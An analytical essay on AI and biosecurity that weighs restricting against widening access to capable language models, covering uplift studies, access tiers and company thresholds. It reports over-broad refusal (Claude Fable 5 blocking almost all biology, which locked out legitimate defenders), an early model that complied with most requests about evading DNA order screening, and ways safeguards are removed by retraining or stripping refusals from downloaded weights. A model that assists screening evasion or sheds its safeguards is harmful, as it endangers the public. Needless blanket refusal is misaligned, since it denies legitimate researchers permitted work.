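# Would wide access to language models help defenders or attackers in biosecurity, and should access to capable models be restricted?

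## Attackers, defenders and the ways a model can be released

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to the deliberate misuse of biology, such as releasing a dangerous virus. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes it from biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research. The two overlap in practice, since a vaccine works the same way however the outbreak started. OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, counts natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse as biological threats.

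Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now answer detailed questions about biology. A vaccine team could use an explanation of how a certain virus enters human cells, but so could someone planning an attack. Knowledge and tools that can serve both purposes are called "dual-use". Whether a model makes people safer from biological attack therefore depends on who can use it and what it lets each of them do that they could not do before. Some people conclude that developers should restrict the most capable models, and others that everyone should have them. A third group wants defenders to get stronger access than the public after passing a check.

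### The defenders' work

In this debate, a defender is anyone who does biosecurity work, from a public health agency to a company that makes DNA to order. Defenders do much of this work before any attack. DNA suppliers can check what each customer orders and who the customer is, which is called synthesis screening. Surveillance teams watch for unusual disease. Once an outbreak starts, laboratories diagnose cases, epidemiologists model the spread and trace contacts, and drug companies work on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics).

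The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, groups these measures by when they act. Screening helps a society resist an attack, early detection and quarantine help it absorb one, and stockpiles of countermeasures help it recover. Some defences, such as reducing the spread of disease through indoor air, work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. The report adds that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures would work against threats that involve AI.

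Preparedness may also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a plan from RAND, an American research organisation, that treats public health readiness as a form of deterrence, on the theory that an attacker who expects a fast and competent response has less reason to try.

Language models could plausibly help with many of these jobs. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of a life-sciences model for defensive projects such as epidemiological modelling, biosurveillance and countermeasure development. Nearly all of this work would be just as useful in a bad flu season.

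### Who might attack, and what stands in the way

Attackers fall into three rough classes: individuals acting alone, groups such as terrorist organisations and cults, and states. These classes lack quite different things.

States have had the largest biological weapons programmes. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites the Soviet programme as an example, and Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports the US State Department's assessment that North Korea now has a national offensive programme. Although such states have money and trained scientists, they have mostly held back from using these weapons because they are imprecise and hard to control. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) gives two examples. The United States left the weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had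 a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted that they would work and feared retaliation.

Some individuals and groups have wanted to cause mass casualties and, as CNAS notes, have tried, with limited success. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead scientist had a PhD in virology. According to Sandbrink, he may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents he worked with, and he failed at a laboratory step even though he had written instructions for it.

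In general terms, an attacker has to clear five barriers: wanting to do it at all, knowing what to do, having the skill to do it, getting the materials, and escaping notice meanwhile. Skill is the one that people outside laboratories tend to underrate. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink divides it into three kinds, and a language model would bear on each differently:

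- "Somatic" knowledge lives in the hands, like the feel of using a pipette. A chatbot leaves it largely untouched.
- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that nobody bothered to document but that someone could put into words. A model might supply these.
- "Communal" knowledge comes from many specialists working together. A model that draws on several disciplines at once might replace part of it.

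A large team can pool its skills but is hard to hide. Sandbrink cites the difficulty of coordinating large teams covertly as a limit on both the Soviet and the Iraqi bioweapons programmes. Software that let three people do the work of thirty would ease that problem, even if it contained no information that the larger team lacked.

Models can also change people's intent. If a model makes a laboratory task look achievable, more people may attempt it, which would raise the chance that someone succeeds even if the model gives each of them very little real help.

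### Language models and biological design tools

Sandbrink's paper is the usual starting point for distinguishing the two kinds of AI in this debate, language models and biological design tools. Language models learn from text. They can combine many sources, explain a topic at a beginner's level, and raise considerations the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink argues that their main effect is to make existing knowledge easier to reach. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design molecules. They mainly help experts, and may let them make things that nobody could make before.

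Language models alone would put existing capabilities within reach of more people, while design tools alone would increase the harm that a few skilled people could do. Together, they could enable many people to cause that greater harm, and Sandbrink is most concerned about this combination. For a state programme, design tools could matter more than language models, because making weapons more predictable and easier to target would remove one of the reasons states have had for not pursuing biological weapons.

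Sandbrink himself called most of these risks speculative in 2023. The division is also not exact, because a design tool whose output worked the first time, without laboratory testing, would help beginners too. AI-generated designs currently often fail and need testing, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report also describes a continuing dispute over whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or mostly enables novices.

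Companies serve many of the best language models from their own computers, whereas developers of design tools have tended to give their tools away. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones closely. Of the tools that the survey classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the potentially dangerous share at 23 per cent of the leading tools, which means that about eight out of thirteen were fully open-source.

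Agents now connect the two kinds of system. An agent is a language model that plans a task and operates other software to carry it out. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can already manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise needed to use those tools.

### Uplift

The standard measure of what a model adds is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with only the internet and other existing resources. If *p₁* is the chance that a person completes the task with the model and *p₀* is the chance without it, the uplift is *p₁ − p₀*.

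Uplift can be stated in percentage points or as a relative increase in successes, and quoting only one can make the same result look trivial or alarming. In a made-up example, 30 in 100 people finish a task using the internet, and 36 in 100 finish when they also have a model. The uplift is six percentage points, or a fifth more successes. If the figures were one and two in 100, the uplift would be only one percentage point, but successes would have doubled.

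The measure is meaningful only with a comparison group. Sandbrink describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to gather a worrying amount of information relevant to causing a pandemic. But no second group tried the same thing with a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much of that information was due to the chatbots.

Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, because law, treaties and caution rule it out. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that they often use harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that success at these tasks is evidence about people's ability to make a weapon.

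The baseline also changes over time, because "existing resources" include models that have already been released. A new model may therefore add little to what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for the extra risk that one more release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It warns that a series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large one.

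The definition of uplift covers defenders as well as attackers. An epidemiologist who builds a better outbreak model with AI help than without it has gained uplift, though far fewer people have tried to measure uplift for defenders.

### The offence-defence balance

Attackers and defenders may both gain from the same model, so their gains have to be compared. This comparison is called the offence-defence balance, a term from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on computer security, defines it as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win. A technology favours offence if it makes attacking easier relative to defending.

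The balance between attackers and defenders depends on their circumstances, so it can change even when the technology doesn't. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat AI systems as broadly neutral. Which side a system favors depends, in their account, on how capable it is, who can access it, how easily people can modify it and how it spreads. They think attackers often start with an advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than covering all of them. Far more people work in public health than plan attacks, so wide release reaches many more defenders than attackers, but a clinic gets no protection from a model if it lacks the training or internet connection to use it.

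The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how much they invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model this with contest success functions, formulas that calculate the expected outcome of an attack from each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours offence when levels are low and defence once they are high enough. In the software case, this is because a flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed if both have searched the program only a little, but once the defender has searched thoroughly, there may be no flaws left to find.

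That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that more AI on both sides will end up protecting people. But it assumes that defenders actually make the investment, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out. It also comes from work on software and armies. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, and nothing in medicine moves that fast. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises work by RAND researchers, who conclude that biology currently favours offence. Defenders' one clear advantage is in funding, infrastructure and open science, and the researchers expect it to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

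### Five levels of access

A developer can release a trained model in several ways. The most important part to release or withhold is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven grades of openness, but for biosecurity, sorting the options by who gets access is more useful.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the provider can see | Can the developer undo it? |
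|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable computers, who can also alter it | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | No |
| Public hosted model with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, within the limits that the safeguards set | Requests and answers | Yes, by blocking users or withdrawing the model |
| Vetted access | People and institutions that pass checks on identity and purpose | Requests and answers from known users | Yes, while the model stays on the provider's computers |
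| Government-only use | Selected agencies | Depends on whose computers run it | Usually, unless the agency holds its own copy |
| No release | The developer's own staff | All use | Yes; the developer can release it later |

The biggest change is between the first row and the second. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit how much anyone uses it, investigate abuse, cut people off, update the safeguards and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the company can do none of this to that copy, and the new holder can remove the model's trained refusals. Websites that host the files can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a real obstacle for casual users. A determined user can still find a copy elsewhere.

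Hosting also has limits. Blocking an account ends future use, but the user keeps what they have already learned. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model, and Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections by retraining it. The provider can at least notice such an attempt and revoke access.

Vetted access is the newest of these arrangements in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving advanced capabilities to vetted partners who build biodefence tools. Vetted access can also work without the developer hosting the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests letting only credentialed researchers download certain models, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Those researchers could work privately and modify the model freely, but a single leak would make it openly available.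 *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that choosing people by their field of expertise may shut out contributors whom nobody foresaw.

Clear public examples of government-only use are hard to find. In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, Buntz (2026) reports the closest example, OpenAI's offer to give American agencies early access to its restricted life-sciences model alongside vetted outside developers.

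Even an unreleased model is safe only as long as nobody steals its weights. A thief could remove its safeguards, much as anyone can with an open-weight model, and the developer could not get it back. The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, including some states.

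## The case for restricting access

Supporters of restriction don't need to show that a chatbot has already helped someone start an outbreak. Their argument concerns what could happen, and how little anyone could do about it afterwards. Much of it appears in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), in which the maker of the Claude models places AI-assisted attacks among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Researchers at RAND have supplied other parts. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

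1. Few people today can carry out a large biological attack.
2. Capable models will widen that group.
3. One successful attack can do vast harm.
4. Defences take longer to build than attacks do.
5. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
6. So developers should limit access before anyone has proved that the models cause harm.

### A larger pool of attackers

Would-be attackers have lacked both materials and skill. Anthropic argues that materials are already less of an obstacle, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory supplies are easy to buy. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, also warn that progress in biology may lower the barriers to engineering pathogens. Lack of knowledge and skill therefore matters more in stopping attackers, and a language model might supply both. Unlike a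 website, a model can answer questions from someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure.

Test scores give this some support. The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below experts to comfortably above them, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61 per cent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent, with its biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than most in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that models can already guide motivated users towards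 a weapon. But answering questions well is not the same as succeeding in a laboratory, and uplift trials, which try to measure how much models help people in practice, have given mixed results.

Increasing the number of people able to carry out a large attack would matter a lot even if hardly any of them wanted to kill people. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 10,000 people have the ability, one in 100,000 of them tries in any given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That would mean an average of one successful attack per century. If a model raised the number of capable people to a million and nothing else changed, the average would be one per year.

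Newcomers who rely on a chatbot would probably fail more often than trained virologists. But long scientific training may filter out some of the people most likely to attempt an attack, and a model would remove that filter. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so the example shows only that the rarity of harmful intent stops being reassuring if enough people become able to act on it.

### The harm from one success

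Unlike a chemical weapon, a contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic scale, and that each would give the authorities a chance to notice. The company therefore prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential.

The damage a biological attack could do is usually judged by comparison with COVID-19. Anthropic quotes estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths worldwide and about $16 trillion in harm to the United States. In *The New Bioweapons*, Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024) compare the pandemic to a penetration test, a simulated break-in that a bank commissions to test its computer security. The world's defences did badly, even though nobody had chosen the virus for its effects.

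When the losses would be this large, small probabilities matter. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance each year amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. For this reason, Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in the risk deserves high priority, and it cites preliminary modelling by Luca Righetti in which AI makes attacks materially more likely. But an equally small improvement in the chance of stopping a pandemic is worth just as much, and vaccine developers with access to a model might achieve one. The argument for restriction therefore depends heavily on the claim that attackers can put a new model to use faster than defenders can.

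### Why defence may be harder than attack

The fullest case for that claim is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues. According to the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the study compares attack and defence on five counts and finds that attackers have the advantage on four.

A pathogen starts multiplying as soon as someone releases it, but a vaccine has to be discovered, tested, approved, manufactured and distributed. *The Defender's Advantage*, a blog post arguing that defenders can win this race, says a COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days and describes a goal of 100 days for the next one. If cases doubled every week and nothing else slowed them, they would grow about 16,000-fold in 14 weeks, which is just under 100 days. A faster vaccine would help a lot, but other measures would have to hold the outbreak back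 until it arrived.

The study estimates that making a dangerous pathogen costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff keep costing billions whether or not an attack comes. The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because their spending also protects people from natural disease and governments can afford far more than terrorist groups can. The cost gap matters most for defences with no everyday use, since governments cut these first when budgets are tight.

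There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and someone might engineer others. An attacker needs only one and can choose when and where to use it, while defenders have to prepare for all of them everywhere. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, reduce this disadvantage, and the study's remedies include investing more in them.

**Tolerance for failure.** Attackers can fail and try again, whereas a single pathogen that defenders miss could cause a global catastrophe. This is the weakest of the four arguments. A failed attempt uses up money and can attract police attention, and defenders who miss a release can still contain the outbreak through quarantine, treatment and vaccination.

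Defenders have the advantage in the fifth comparison, resources, partly because attackers have to work in secret. Secrecy can help attackers, since preparations for a biological attack may give few outward signs, and Anthropic lists the possible lack of early warning among its reasons for concern. But it also keeps them from attending conferences or calling a colleague who has done the procedure before. A language model could make up for some of that isolation. It would do much less for a scientist at a public health agency, who can already consult colleagues.

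The study doesn't weigh its five counts against each other, so the four-to-one tally doesn't measure the overall balance. It's also a study of biology in general, not of AI. An existing advantage for attackers doesn't by itself show that a new tool would increase it, and a model that cut months off vaccine development would help defenders where they are weakest. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as the capabilities of states and armed groups, and say that this complicates any simple idea of a balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects to the idea of a single balance, and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but finds it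 conceivable that future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and still argue that attackers would benefit sooner than defenders. Someone with bad intentions can question a new model on the day it comes out, while a defender has to turn the model's help into a working surveillance system, or into a drug or vaccine that must go through clinical trials. If that is right, the asymmetries make a good case for delaying access until defences have caught up, but a weaker one for keeping a model closed permanently.

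### Acting before there is proof

Supporters of restriction think access should be limited before harm appears, because in biology the first clear evidence of harm might be a pandemic. They think the usual approach to a dangerous product, which is to sell it and withdraw it if harm appears, would therefore fail. The argument for acting early is strongest against publishing a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards.

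Some would restrict access to more than language models. Axios quotes Guerra, a member of the RAND team, who worries about freely available biological tools and data. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that "legitimate scientists" can still use the datasets most open to misuse. Much of biology has been done in the open for good reasons, and closing parts of it could slow research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

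Both companies have acted on this argument by defining levels of biological capability and attaching safeguards to each. Anthropic did so first, activating its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons.

Anthropic restricted Opus 4 even though the model's result in a company trial was below the threshold for ASL-3. In the trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. The Risk Report gives the threshold as 2.8 times.

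Anthropic kept Opus 4 on the market under ASL-3 but added classifiers that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of biological and chemical information. Users with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants after manual vetting. The company also pays outsiders who find ways past the safeguards, and it strengthened its protection of the model's weights against theft.

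OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT agent* that it would treat the release as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give the kind of help that defines that level. Its protections now include refusals trained into the model and separate classifiers around it.

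Each company also has a second, higher threshold. In the table, CB stands for "chemical and biological".

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Where the companies' models stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential | Anthropic treats its top models as having reached it |
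| OpenAI's High | Meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have reached it |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Take the place of the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short |
| OpenAI's Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | OpenAI has not given its models this rating in biology |

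The lower thresholds concern novices and known weapons, and the higher ones concern experts and new weapons.

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain work in biology and computer security. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division for the November versions.

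Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.1 gives some indication of how close these models are to the higher threshold. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it had added, from 0 for nothing beyond a textbook to 4 for the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The flaws the testers found would hinder a novice most: the model rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could achieve, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

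Anthropic was less sure about the earlier Mythos 5 in June. It placed that model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the company's models deserve a Critical rating but isn't confident. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biology capability.

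### Where precaution stops

"We can't rule it out" is an easy standard to meet. Models keep improving, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and researchers can test only harmless substitutes for the real tasks, so a company could keep failing to rule out danger for as long as it builds models. Anthropic lists the disagreement over hands-on skill and the limits on testing among its reasons for significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors.

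Anthropic's practice up to February 2026 gives this worry some support. Since Opus 4, the company had required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability, and it kept its expensive human trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had scored 1.70 times the control group's result and stayed under the lighter rules. There was therefore a threshold, but no test that a frontier model could pass to be placed below it. In September the company even applied extra restrictions on dual-use biology to Mythos 5.1, a model it had judged to be under the higher threshold.

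The reasons for restriction have widened too. In 2025 Anthropic was mainly concerned about people with basic training, but by the time it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it was also concerned about states. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that several countries probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes that a frontier model could speed up. So Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad.

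That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had since cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This is decent evidence that a developer can relax precautions when they block too much legitimate work. It's less comforting for defenders, because many of them work in virology, and those who haven't passed Anthropic's vetting still can't use the model for it.

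Supporters of restriction could give a better answer by tying the restrictions to the state of the defences. If the problem is that defences take longer to build, access can widen as they come into service. The RAND study's remedies would make a reasonable checklist: faster review of vaccines and treatments, protection that works against many pathogens, and wider screening of DNA orders. Such a rule would have an end point and would give governments a reason to build defences faster. None of the four thresholds in the table works this way, because they describe only what a model can do, regardless of how good the defences are.

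### Can the companies be trusted on the danger?

Much of the evidence that models widen the pool of attackers comes from companies that sell those models. Warning that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous also helps advertise it. Costly safety rules burden small competitors more than large ones, and a ban on publishing capable weights would remove the free alternative to these companies' products. Fable 5 already combines safety restrictions with commercial ones. Mowshowitz points out that some of its restrictions are meant to stop Anthropic's rivals from using it for advanced AI research.

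A seller also has the opposite interest, in finding its next model safe enough to release. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and release of models passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because this kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. By August it had rewritten its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help. Anthropic had argued for precaution, but its biology classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company may therefore be biased towards overstating the danger of AI in general and understating the danger of the model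 it is about to sell.

In the companies' favour, they restrict access even though blocking nearly all biology on a flagship product annoys paying customers. Anthropic also disclosed the lapse with its contractors in its own risk report, and it has acknowledged that its staff disagree about how large the biological risk is. A company that wanted only to frighten people would be unlikely to publish either.

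Outside testing is more reliable than trust in good character. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that, with the outer classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in a test about evading DNA order screening. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout. The public would not have learned of this gap from the company's own rating of the model.

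Even so, outside testers have ties to the companies. SecureBio has advised Anthropic on its view of the threat and helped build some of its tests. It also depends on developers for early access, although it kept control of its methods in the OpenAI assessment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which uses only published evidence, highlights how much Anthropic's judgement depends on labour-intensive exercises with human experts. Outsiders can't easily repeat those exercises without the unsafeguarded model.

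Other parts of the argument, such as contagion, slow vaccine development and the impossibility of recalling published weights, depend little on testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their testimony matters most on how much their models add to what an attacker could already do. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested Anthropic's models before release and could check this, but the arrangement was voluntary when Anthropic described it in September 2025.

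## The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that restricting language models to slow the few people who want to cause an outbreak would also slow the many who work with disease, such as nurses, laboratory technicians, epidemiologists and students. They think this could leave the public less safe. Restriction would also let a few companies decide who may use the best tools in biology.

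The most widely backed statement of this view is an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It was published on 24 July, when some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories accept that published weights can't be recalled, but they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "access to models with comparable capabilities". They make this argument about computer security and don't mention biology, so applying it to outbreaks requires further argument.

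"Wide access" can mean published weights or a hosted model that anyone can use with few limits on biology. The argument from numbers applies to both, while the arguments about scrutiny and independence mostly depend on published weights.

### Many defenders, few attackers

Health workers alone number in the tens of millions, while very few people outside state programmes have ever tried to carry out a large biological attack. If a model makes everyone who uses it slightly better at their work, nearly all of the improvement goes to people who mean no harm.

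Those people are also spread out, which matters because the first patients in an outbreak go to the nearest clinic. If cases double every week, a clinic that notices something odd three weeks sooner catches the outbreak at an eighth of the size. A small open-weight model can run on a local computer, so it can be used despite a poor internet connection, one of the obstacles that Corsi and colleagues list.

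A provider that wants to serve only defenders has to decide beforehand who they are. During COVID-19, aerosol physicists and sewage engineers did important work, but few people would have put them on a list of biosecurity experts in 2019. Wide access lets people like them use the models without first being identified as defenders.

Some biologists make the same case for their own tools. According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), many researchers consider AI protein design a net benefit to biodefence, partly because it can quickly produce antitoxins. The argument from numbers depends on language models also bringing defenders real gains like these.

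Supporters also point out that tuberculosis kills more than a million people every year, whereas large biological attacks have been very rare. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median death toll on Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. The median is a poor guide here, though. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed ten million people, the median would be zero, but the average would be 100,000.

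Alexander's argument about timing is better. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he thinks an AI-assisted attack that killed two people would make governments act. Restrictions could therefore wait for such a warning. He concedes that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the warning might never come. The argument also works better for hosted models, because a later ban would not remove weights that people had already downloaded.

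### Compared with what?

The marginal-risk argument judges a model's release only by the risk it adds, however large the total risk is. If would-be attackers can already get most of what a model offers from textbooks, journals and a search engine, restricting the model would barely hinder them and would make defenders' work somewhat harder.

OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2025, when it published the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company emphasized the change in malicious capabilities "relative to existing technologies" because it could do so little once the weights were public. It compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with closed models. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2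 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open-weight models did about as well, so by that measure OpenAI gave attackers little that they couldn't already download.

But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The added risk was small partly because earlier releases had raised the baseline nearly to expert level.

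This shifting baseline is the main weakness of the marginal-risk argument. If every new model raised the yearly chance of an attack by 5 per cent, and developers approved each one because 5 per cent is small, twenty releases would multiply the chance by about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Its remedy is for companies or regulators to decide first how much total risk they will tolerate. It also notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, which gives some support to the case for wide access.

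A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users can retrain an open-weight model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 as a case where better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still trick the model into answering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the benefits of open weights as clear but their added risk over closed models as uncertain.

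If a model offers attackers nothing beyond a textbook, it probably offers defenders nothing more either, and little is lost by restricting it. Supporters of wide access can claim that the same model does little harm and much good only if defenders lack what it supplies and attackers lack something else. That's plausible. A public health laboratory has equipment, materials and trained staff, so good advice may be the main thing it lacks. An isolated attacker who gets the same advice still lacks the rest. This argument weakens as models get better at replacing hands-on experience.

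### *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published evidence on two ways AI might help an attacker: language models could supply information and plans, and biological design tools could help create new agents. The review found little sign of added risk.

The evidence on language models came from four studies. One was the student exercise Sandbrink had described, which had no comparison group. RAND randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, then scored their attack plans and found no significant difference. OpenAI ran a trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish the sample size. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had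 worked on three of the four studies.

Peppin and colleagues called this evidence immature because the samples were small and some of the methods unpublished. It also covered only the early steps of an attack, and nobody had tested whether better information led to success in making or releasing anything. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and materials. They thought design tools also posed limited risk, because the tools still did poorly on some ordinary drug-discovery tasks and training data was scarce. They concluded that popular concerns about AI and biorisk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence".

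That was a fair description of limited research, but it was weak evidence of safety because a trial with 45 people can easily miss a real effect. The summary table's caption also overstates the findings. According to the caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

Most of the team came from universities, including Stanford, MIT, Cambridge and Princeton, or from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Three worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI. Both companies publish model weights and later signed the July 2026 letter. The review deserves the same caution as Anthropic's warnings about danger, though these affiliations don't make it wrong.

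Several of its claims are now out of date. Those four studies tested models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation or older. When Peppin and colleagues published the final version in June 2025, they added newer evidence, including Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed people on several biology benchmarks. They now described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is evidence against the claim that models add nothing significant to planning, because people with the model wrote much better attack plans than people without it.

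Peppin and colleagues also judged that language models without specialised biological data were unlikely to present a risk. General-purpose models have since outperformed virologists at troubleshooting in the virologists' own specialities. Researchers have begun to run the laboratory trials that the review found missing, with mixed results. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, considers the physical barriers still important but weakening. The review's advice to study every step of an attack, and not just the information a chatbot can provide, has held up much better than its assessment of the models.

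### Openness as a safety measure

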